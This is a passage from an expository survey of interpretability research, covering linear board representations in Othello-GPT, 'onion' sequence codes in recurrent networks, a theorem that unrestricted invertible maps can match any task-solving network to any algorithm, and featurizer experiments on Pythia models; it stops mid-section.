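Whether a code is linear depends on which variable one looks for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron could be a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. In the Othello model, the evidence for "mine" and "yours" as variables goes beyond a preference for linear codes. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, attend only to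 the current player's moves, and others attend only to the opponent's.

The board does not explain everything the network does. Late in a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without an edit.

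### Later tests of the Othello result

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. A baseline based on who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, as if discs never changed color, correctly identified 80% of squares as black, white or empty. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations scored only 74.5%, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The nonlinear probe scored 89.2%. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels instead of black and white, the linear probe scored 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the corresponding baseline and a perfect score. Garg trained these probes on less data than the earlier studies used, so the probes' scores may be too low.

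Other work has found the linear code in networks besides the original one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found it in Othello models of different depths and showed that changing it in certain layers changes the predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes evidence that it appears even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *MetaOthello* (2026) found it in networks trained on games with altered rules and in networks trained on a mixture of games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. This result supports the claim that such models represent a board, but it is weaker evidence about which variable they use for the discs.

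The 192 linear directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states, also have structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each state, and a linear map from the activation to a matrix *B*. The score for square *s* being in state *c* is *r*ₛᵀ*B f*꜀. With the vectors fixed after training, this score is still a linear function of the activation, so the result refines the linear account. The probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes, and edits based on it left almost no errors in the predicted moves.

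### Storing a sequence at several scales

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied a case where the linear account failed. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and stores all its information about earlier symbols in a single vector, its state. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of each new input enters the state. The networks read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Networks with 48 numbers in the state repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, those with 64 repeated 97%, and those with 128 or more repeated practically all of them.

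The smallest networks seem to use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs in the sequence and mark its position by size, with the first symbol largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to get at the next. The obvious linear solution would instead give each position its own subspace of the state.

They illustrated the idea with a toy model in which each symbol is 0.4 times as large as the one before. Suppose the symbols A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The scales for the three positions are 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so the sequence B, A, B becomes

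1·(0, 1, 0) + 0.4·(1, 0, 0) + 0.16·(0, 1, 0) = (0.4, 1.16, 0).

The sequence can be read back like this:

1. The second entry is the largest, so the first symbol is B. Subtracting 1·B leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0).
2. The first entry is now the largest, so the next symbol is A. Subtracting 0.4·A leaves (0, 0.16, 0).
3. Only the second entry is left, so the last symbol is B.

The factor must be below 0.5 so that all the later symbols together cannot outweigh the current one. With a factor of 0.7, the sequence A, B, B would become (1, 1.19, 0), and the first symbol read back would be B instead of A. The real networks receive each symbol they output as their next input, which identifies what to subtract.

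This code needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols, whereas a network that stores every combination of symbol and position separately needs 270, which is a lot to fit into 48 or 64 dimensions.

### Why swapping subspaces fails

Csordás and colleagues first looked for linear codes with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learned which rotated coordinates belonged to which position. They then swapped some positions' coordinates between two runs and checked whether the network repeated the expected mixture of the two sequences.

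The three-symbol example shows why this cannot work on an onion code. Changing the first symbol from A to B adds (−1, 1, 0) to the state, and changing the second from A to B adds (−0.4, 0.4, 0). A swap that affects only the second position would have to transfer all of the second difference and none of the first. But the two differences point in the same direction, so any linear projection that keeps one also keeps the other.

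In the real networks, linear swaps worked well only when the state was large. Csordás and colleagues also tried giving each pair of neighboring symbols its own subspace, which helped the medium-sized networks. The table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the right sequence:

| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
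| One subspace per neighboring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A success rate of zero could also mean that DAS has trouble with small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs and so could not peel off the layers of an onion representation. In those with a state of 64 numbers, swapping the subspaces for neighboring pairs succeeded 95% of the time. DAS can therefore find linear subspaces in a network of that size if they exist.

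### An edit that follows the formula

The idea for the onion edit came from how the gates behaved. In a network with 1,024 numbers in its state, different gates shut sharply at different points in the sequence, which reserved separate parts of the state for separate positions. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

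To replace the symbol at position *j*, the edit adds the difference between two symbol vectors at that position's scale:

*h*′ = *h* + *s*ⱼ ⊙ (*E*ₙₑᵥᵥ − *E*ₒₗₔ), where *s*ⱼ = *gγ*ʲ + *βj* + *b*.

Here *h* is the state, the *E*s are the vectors of the new and old symbols, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Csordás and colleagues kept the network fixed and learned one vector per symbol, plus the vectors *g*, *γ*, *β* and *b* that set the scales. In the example, changing the second symbol of B, A, B from A to C means adding 0.4·(C − A). This gives (0, 1.16, 0.4), which reads back as B, C, B.

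The edit produced the right sequence 87% of the time in networks with a 64-dimensional state. Setting *γ* and *β* to 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, reduced this to 21%.

The symbol vectors and scales also give a featurizer. Its coordinates are the symbol at each position plus the rest of the state, and a weighted sum turns them back into a state. It is only approximately invertible, because the probe that reads off the symbols sometimes makes mistakes. Unlike with the usual featurizers, the source run in an interchange intervention supplies only the identity of a symbol, and the learned vector for that symbol takes the place of the source's own activation.

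### Why a short formula is better evidence than a flexible map

For a state of 64 numbers, the onion edit has 2,176 parameters, more than the 2,016 that can vary independently in a rotation of 64 dimensions. More importantly, its formula is more restrictive than a flexible nonlinear map. A symbol must have the same vector at every position, and the scales must follow one simple curve. The edit also depends only on the position and the two symbols involved, so it cannot adapt its correction to the rest of the sequence, as a generic invertible neural network could.

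Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that looser constraints on the mapping may admit too many claims about what a system represents. A tighter formula makes predictions that can fail. For example, the onion edit succeeded only 41% of the time on the networks of size 64 that could not peel an onion, even though those networks had learned the task perfectly.

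A flexible probe was not enough to find the code either. At size 64, a generic MLP probe recovered the whole sequence from the smaller networks' states only 4% of the time, and a linear probe 1%. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time, using the same kind of scaling formula, recovered it 97% of the time.

The onion edit's success does not by itself prove that a network uses an onion code. The edit also succeeded 94% of the time on the largest networks, even though they have a separate linear subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can imitate those subspaces by giving different entries of the state different rates of decay. For the small networks, the evidence for an onion code also includes the failure of the linear swaps and the gates that close together. All of this evidence comes from GRUs trained on one artificial task. An onion code is also only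 useful for memories that a network reads in order.

### From an onion to a spiral

An explicit formula also gives later researchers something specific to correct. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested the onion code on an LSTM, another type of gated recurrent network, trained to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words sound by sound. As the onion code predicts, later sounds added less to the network's state. But the code also predicts that the same sound adds a vector in the same direction at every position, and the measured directions were similar at neighboring positions but nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

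They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which the scale shrinks with position while the direction turns by a steady angle. They compared the two by changing one sound of a word in the network's state and checking whether it pronounced the intended result:

| Intervention | Real word into made-up word | Made-up word into real word |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| One subspace per two positions | 17.3% | 22.7% |
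| Onion edit | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Spiral edit | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth sound onward, where the onion's scales are close together and a second signal of position helps most. Extra parameters do not explain the advantage, because the spiral's scaling formula has fewer than the onion's. Adding rotation to a scale that only shrinks raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the original onion formula, whose linear term lets the scale grow again, lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%.

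The edits' accuracy also depended on which sounds can follow one another in English. When Momeni and colleagues excluded made-up words containing three-sound combinations absent from the training words, the spiral edit's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.6%. The original experiment could not have revealed this effect because it used random sequences, which have no such rules. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network and expect that networks of other sizes may use a different code.

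## The theorem that any network matches any algorithm

The onion edit was informative because its formula was so constrained that the edit could have failed. A featurizer that can be any invertible function lacks that constraint. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that solves its task, some invertible map lets the network pass every interchange intervention for that algorithm. An example with two neurons can show how this happens.

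### An algorithm that the network does not run

The earlier neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ are each +1 or −1. If the rest of the network outputs *h*₁ and ignores *h*₂, the algorithm "compute *v* = *h*₁*h*₂, then multiply *v* by *h*₂" indirectly produces the same outputs as the network, because *v* × *h*₂ = *h*₁ × *h*₂² = *h*₁.

To test this algorithm, use the featurizer *φ*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*v*, *h*₂). Its inverse turns (*v*, *h*₂) back into the activation (*v* × *h*₂, *h*₂). Swapping *v* combines the source's *v* with the base's *h*₂, so there are four cases:

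| Source's *v* | Base's *h*₂ | Decoded activation (*h*₁, *h*₂) | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction, *v* × *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | +1 | +1 |

Each row covers four of the sixteen pairs of base and source, so IIA is 100%. The base and source have different values of *v* in eight of the pairs, and the output flips in all eight, so the network does not pass merely because swaps leave the output unchanged. Swapping *h*₂ instead of *v* also works for every pair, because it combines the base's *v* with the source's *h*₂ and leads to the same four rows.

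But the multiplication happens in the featurizer's inverse, not in the network, where flipping the second neuron never changes the output. When a researcher changes the coordinate *h*₂ and holds *v* fixed, the inverse also flips the first neuron, which determines the output. *v* controls the output under this featurizer, but swapping *v* under the featurizer (*v*, *h*₁) leaves the output unchanged. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out, exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable.

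### Five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues' theorem extends this to networks with many layers and algorithms with many variables. "Any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right answer on every input, so a network that adds cannot match an algorithm for subtraction. For each such algorithm, there is an invertible map at every layer under which all interchange interventions have the predicted effect. This includes swaps of several variables at once, and swaps that take a value from a run that already contains a swap. The theorem assumes the following:

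1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images are countable, but vectors of arbitrary real numbers are not.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the activations always determine the input.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie for first place.
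4. The network has enough room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, variables that depend on others can go in later layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

### How the proof builds the map

Sutter and colleagues construct the map one layer at a time. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and we want to show that one of its layers holds the carry digit, whether or not the network uses carries. To keep the example small, let the layer have two coordinates, one for the carry and one spare.

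1. Give every activation a code. The inputs are countable, so the activations they produce are countable too, whereas there are uncountably many real numbers. We can therefore give each activation a number in each coordinate that no other activation has there. Say the activation for 17+25 gets the code (0.31, 0.58) and the one for 30+47 gets (0.74, 0.12).
2. Read the variables off the codes. Different inputs have different activations, so a single coordinate is enough to identify the input and, with it, the value of every variable. Only 30+47 has 0.74 as its first coordinate, so 0.74 stands for a carry of 0.
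3. Work out what each swap should do. With 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source, swapping the carry coordinate gives (0.74, 0.58), a code that no sum produces by itself. The first number stands for a carry of 0 and the second for the sum 17+25, so the algorithm predicts 32.
4. Choose an activation that gives this output. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network answer 32. Because the network is continuous and 32 wins without a tie, every activation close enough to that one also gives 32. There are uncountably many of these and only countably many are taken, so we can let (0.74, 0.58) decode to one that is still free.

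Doing this for every possible swap, with a different free activation each time, defines the map on all the codes that matter. The map then extends easily to an invertible map on the whole space. The spare coordinate preserves the identity of the base input for the next layer, where the construction starts again. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, whose outputs no choice of map can change.

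The decoder is in effect an answer key. Whoever builds it runs the algorithm for every swap, records the answer, and finds an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The network only needs to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting that requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

The theorem proves only that a map exists. The construction doesn't guarantee that the map is continuous, compact or learnable from examples, and its codes need unlimited precision. A rotation has a fixed number of adjustable angles, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long answer key. The proof therefore fails if the featurizer is restricted to rotations. However, *Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps can find spurious pathways, and that more expressive maps make this more likely. The theorem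 also doesn't establish how flexible a map must be to match a network to an arbitrary algorithm. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, trained reversible networks were flexible enough to match an algorithm to language models with random weights.

### Do trained language models meet the assumptions?

Sutter and colleagues proved the second assumption for randomly initialized transformers. This left open whether a network could learn during training to discard information it doesn't need. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to trained models and strengthened it. Sutter and colleagues compared the activations at all positions together, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the final activation at the last position alone is different for every prompt.

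The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is analytic, meaning a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some weights always separate the two prompts, such as weights that make an attention head attend only to the first word where they differ. Random starting weights therefore give two different prompts the same activations with probability zero. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of possible weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without, so training doesn't make the activations match either.

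This holds for any finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. There are exceptions, such as a model in which someone has given two vocabulary items the same vector. Rounding could also cause collisions, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for them in real models. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collision. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collision among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

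They also recovered the prompts with an algorithm that works through the text one token at a time, trying candidates until one produces the observed activation. Given the activations at every position of one layer in GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, averaging 28 seconds per prompt.

A network computes its final activation from each earlier layer, so prompts with different final activations must also have different activations at every earlier layer. The second assumption therefore holds for the prompts themselves. Sutter and colleagues' proof also requires later layers to keep the artificial activations created by swaps distinct, which the new result does not cover. Nikolaou and colleagues see their finding as a sound basis for probing and causal analysis, because missing information can no longer explain a probe's failure. But the finding is a problem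 for unrestricted featurizers, because a trained model's activations contain everything the map needs to identify the prompt and look up an answer.

The other assumptions are also fairly realistic. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes building blocks of modern networks that, for almost all weights, can produce almost any output vector, which supports the third assumption. The final step, which turns an activation into a score for every word, can still leave some words that never get the highest score, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens. A network that makes occasional mistakes satisfies the fifth assumption once we restrict the inputs to those it gets right. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so uncountable sets don't strictly exist in them, but a layer of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has up to 2⁸¹⁹² possible activations, far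 more than any experiment could use.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers have argued about a similar result since the 1980s. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock exposed to its surroundings is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so call its states over four minutes *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄. If we define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. As Shagrir explains in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, these claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organization,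 which is a problem for anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough to have a mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton, a system must also be such that it would have moved to the state the automaton prescribes if it had been in a different state or received a different input. Chalmers also objected to arbitrary states such as "*s*₁ or *s*₃". His account of implementation therefore uses automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Very few systems meet this standard by accident. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that over a finite period every open system implements the trace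 of a program, which is the sequence of states the program goes through in one run.

Interchange interventions seem to test what Chalmers asked for, because they show what the network would have done if one variable had been different, and they test each variable separately. Sutter and colleagues' map passes all of these tests, which is why Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem "an even stronger triviality argument" than Putnam's. The theorem doesn't apply to rocks, because it requires a network that solves the task. But for such networks, it shows that causal and counterfactual tests alone cannot rule out trivial mappings.

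Chalmers's objection to arbitrary states still applies, because a code in which 0.74 stands for 30+47 is as arbitrary as "*s*₁ or *s*₃". Requiring each variable to correspond to a separate physical part, which in a network would mean separate neurons, would exclude such codes, but it would also exclude rotations. Geiger and colleagues point out that in a network trained to compare pairs of objects, the causal variables appeared only after a rotation.

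Another reply concerns where the computing takes place. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* observes that, by Putnam's logic, a list of consecutive integers implements any program, since step 1 corresponds to the number 1 and step 2 to the number 2. Such a mapping only lists the steps of the computation, and so does Sutter and colleagues' decoder, which someone can fill in only by running the algorithm. This suggests checking how much of the algorithm a featurizer carries out itself. It is hard to decide how much is too much, since any featurizer that undoes a nonlinear code has to compute something.

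### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. By their definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some invertible map. If the map is unrestricted, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

Geiger and colleagues defend this definition by appealing to the interventionist view of causation, on which a causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and how one could control it. Even a contrived map does this perfectly, because anyone who has it can set one of the algorithm's variables to any value that occurs in some run, leave the other variables alone, and get exactly the output that the algorithm predicts. In the two-neuron network, setting *v* to −1 while *h*₂ is +1 produces −1 every time. They even read the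 proof as a recipe for constructing such controls. They find it hard to imagine what more we could ask for if we only want to explain how one fixed system turns a known list of inputs into outputs.

They agree that this kind of implementation may explain very little. Their example is a circuit for a task with two pairs of objects, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair separately, then compares the two results. Their circuit instead computes the answer from all four objects in one step and passes it to the output. It also records whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use the record.

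This circuit has the same structure as the two-neuron network. Let *h*₁ be its answer and *h*₂ its unused record, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Then *v* = *h*₁*h*₂ is +1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the circuit implements the natural algorithm under the map (*v*, *h*₂). Geiger and colleagues grant that we may still be reluctant to say that it solves the task this way, and they attribute this to our standards for good explanations. We usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs, after further training, or on a task whose limits are vague.

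Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child really checks each pair and compares the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided the child can tell them apart. A mapping that fits only the shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Geiger and colleagues' main evidence that causal variables help with such predictions comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). In it, Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of five kinds of task. In one, the model has to judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. They first used DAS with linear maps to locate the task's causal variables on ordinary prompts. They then changed details that shouldn't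 matter, for example by replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies a variable's value from the run on the new prompt into runs on ordinary prompts that the model has answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, so the method predicts a correct answer to the new prompt. Huang and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results on the price task:

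| Method | Ordinary prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer (best variant) | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary prompts but fell close to chance when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation came first on eight of the ten tests with altered prompts and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

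These results show that a causal variable can predict behavior on new inputs, but all the maps were linear, so we can't infer from them how a contrived nonlinear map would do. A secondary finding, more relevant to the theorem, is that variables with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that, between two representations with similar IIA, we might prefer the one that better predicts the model's correctness. An unrestricted map can always reach an IIA of 100%, so this second measure is most useful where IIA stops being informative.

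### Whether prediction settles the question

An algorithm that matches a network on every tested input can still fail on the next one. For any such network, one could build a second that is identical except for a few extra neurons that change the answer on one untested input. Both networks would pass the same tests, but the algorithm would be wrong about the second. Researchers can rule this out only by assuming something about how networks treat new inputs, so success on new inputs is evidence for the algorithm but not proof. Every empirical science has this problem, so it isn't a special weakness of Geiger and colleagues' reply.

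An explanation can also be wrong before any of its predictions fail, which is a harder problem. Suppose a network copies the first of its two inputs, and researchers test it only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). A map that attributes the output to the second input passes both tests. Testing (1, 0) exposes the mistake, because the network outputs 1 and the map's algorithm predicts 0, but the explanation was wrong about the mechanism before that test.

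New inputs also can't rule out the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, because that map covers every possible input. They can rule out maps that researchers train on some inputs and test on others, because a map that has only memorized its training inputs will fail on new ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. Geiger and colleagues add that contrived maps seem very hard to find, since even reversible neural networks could not learn them. But when Sutter and colleagues tried three algorithms on a small network for comparing pairs, the reversible networks failed on only one and matched the other two almost perfectly.

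The map (*v*, *h*₂) is harder to rule out because it is a one-line formula with nothing to memorize. In the pair-matching circuit, it keeps working on new objects as long as *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both right. Exposing it requires an input on which the unused record *h*₂ is wrong. Suppose both pairs match, and the circuit correctly computes *h*₁ = +1 but wrongly records *h*₂ = −1. The map then gives *v* = −1, which wrongly indicates that the second pair differs. Huang and colleagues' method would copy this *v* into a run where *h*₂ is correctly +1, get −1 instead of +1, and predict a wrong answer. But the circuit's answer is right because the two errors cancel. An error in a variable that the circuit really used would not be so harmless. If *h*₂ is never wrong, though, no choice of inputs will reveal the difference.

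The reply therefore partly replaces the question of whether a network implements an algorithm with the question of whether the algorithm keeps predicting what the network does. The new question is better because the answer can be no, but it gives no guidance on which maps to try. Geiger and colleagues expect an algorithm to generalize when the map relies on representations "native to how the system works", which are what a featurizer is supposed to find. They also expect the right restrictions to vary between kinds of systems and tasks, so researchers who use a nonlinear map have to justify its form for the network they are studying.

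## Untrained language models that pass causal tests

The existence theorem does not guarantee that training can find a matching map, and it covers only networks that solve their task. Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible featurizers on real networks, including some with random weights that cannot do the task. Some of these featurizers reached an IIA of 100% on swaps outside their training data.

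### A flexible map that runs backwards

Their featurizer, a reversible residual network, is a stack of layers that each perform two additions. A layer splits the activation into halves *a* and *b*. It adds to *a* an amount that depends only on *b*, then adds to *b* an amount that depends only on the new *a*:

*a*′ = *a* + *F*(*b*)

*b*′ = *b* + *G*(*a*′)

*F* and *G* are small neural networks. The layer is reversible whatever functions they compute, because subtracting *G*(*a*′) from *b*′ recovers *b*, and subtracting *F*(*b*) from *a*′ then recovers *a*.

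Two such layers can build the featurizer (*v*, *h*₁) from the earlier example, where *v* is the product of two neurons that are each +1 or −1. The inputs are *a* = *h*₁ and *b* = *h*₂. The first layer uses *F*(*b*) = 1 − *b* and *G*(*a*′) = 2·max(0, *a*′ − 1). The second uses *F*(*b*) = −2·max(0, *b* − 1) and *G*(*a*′) = *a*′ − 1.

| (*h*₁, *h*₂) | After layer 1 | After layer 2 = (*v*, *h*₁) |
|---|---|---|
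| (+1, +1) | (1, 1) | (+1, +1) |
| (+1, −1) | (3, 3) | (−1, +1) |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (+1, −1) |

One layer is not enough to turn *h*₁ into *v*, because *F* depends only on *h*₂ and so adds the same amount whether *h*₁ is +1 or −1. When *h*₂ is −1, the layer would have to subtract 2 if *h*₁ is +1 and add 2 if it is −1. More layers let later additions build on earlier ones, and more width (more hidden units in *F* and *G*) lets each addition follow a more complicated curve. The functions above bend at most once, but storing a separate correction for each of many inputs would take many units.

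Sutter and colleagues compared this featurizer with a learned rotation and with the identity map. For the identity map, they chose one at a time which neurons to swap.

### Comparing pairs of objects

The first task was the one with two pairs of objects, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Each object was a list of four random numbers. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and got over 99% of answers right. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms:

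- Check each pair, then compare the two results.
- Check the first pair, then do everything else in one step.
- Copy the first object, then do everything else in one step.

The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, IIA for the two algorithms that check pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original work on DAS, but with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. Someone who used only rotations would probably conclude that the network holds the results of the checks in its early layers and has merged them by the third. The apparent location of a variable can therefore depend on which maps researchers allow.

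On a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA for the algorithm that checks both pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA.

A network that fails the task can pass these tests because the tests consist only of swaps. Without a swap, the featurizer and its inverse cancel out, so the network gives its usual wrong answers. A swap between two different inputs creates a new combination of coordinates, and training can shape the inverse to turn this combination into an activation that produces the desired answer. When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the later layers don't have to be very responsive to changes in the activation for this to work. A high IIA therefore means little unless the network also gets the right answers without swaps.

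IIA for the algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the featurizer rather than the algorithm. With 1,000 training swaps, the featurizer could memorize the set, and IIA exceeded 99% on the training data. With 1,280,000, it couldn't fit the set, and IIA on the training data did not exceed 55%.

They also checked whether the network had discarded information about the first object. No two of 1,280,000 inputs produced the same activation, and this held in repeats with ten random seeds. But the network had moved some inputs very close together. Before the first layer, the closest inputs with the same results for both pairs were 0.085 apart, compared with 0.16 for inputs with different results. By the third layer, these distances were 0.00033 and 0.015. The details of the objects remained only as tiny differences, which were probably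 hard for the featurizer to use.

### Choosing between two names

The second task, indirect object identification, used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models had to complete text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana".

The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. In the example, the giver is named second, so the algorithm answers with the first name. If the source sentence is "Ali and Maria found a coin. Ali gave it to", the giver is named first. Replacing the base sentence's value with the source's should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi", with the names still coming from the base. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the featurizer's coordinates at the model's middle layer.

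Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a nonlinear featurizer, all four reached 100% IIA before any training. Full training lowered IIA in the two small models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to reach.

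They then followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Featurizer | When IIA was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | At every checkpoint, including the untrained model |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | At most checkpoints, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
| Rotation | Only approximately, and only in the fully trained model |

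The eight-layer featurizer does not show when the model learned the task, while the rotation's IIA rises roughly with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model encodes the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. The rotation's IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned some of the task. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no causal variable was known to be encoded nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

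The search for a featurizer can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the featurizer's loss barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped sharply. At the reported batch size, the run lasted about 7,800 steps, so stopping a little earlier would have suggested that no good featurizer exists. The researchers also repeated the analysis on five versions of the largest model with different random seeds, and the search failed on one version that had learned the task. They think they had not trained the featurizer well enough.

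### Testing on new names

In these experiments, the training and test data had no sentences in common but used the same names. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the largest model, training the featurizer on one set of names and testing it on another. On the untrained model, even complex featurizers failed. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear featurizer still reached 100% IIA, and the rotation did reasonably well.

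Testing on new sentences rules out a featurizer that has memorized whole sentences, but not one that has learned a separate rule for each name, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes learned a random tag for each word. Such rules are useless for new names. Unlike a model with random weights, a trained model has presumably learned to handle different names in a similar way, so a featurizer that works for some names should also work for others.

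The result is encouraging for featurizers on trained models, but Sutter and colleagues ran this test only on the largest model. We don't know whether featurizers for the small trained models, which never learn the task, would also fail on new names.

Testing on new names also cannot detect a featurizer that has learned to do the task itself. In the pair-matching task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so nearly every object in the test was new. The featurizer still passed over 80% of the tests on an untrained network. It must have learned something general about matching objects, at least for numbers in the range used for training. Larger numbers would be a harder test, but a featurizer that had learned to compare objects exactly would still pass.

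### A hypothesis test with random networks

A more direct check is to run the same analysis on a null model, a network known to lack the mechanism. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues make this a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

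Their test works like this:

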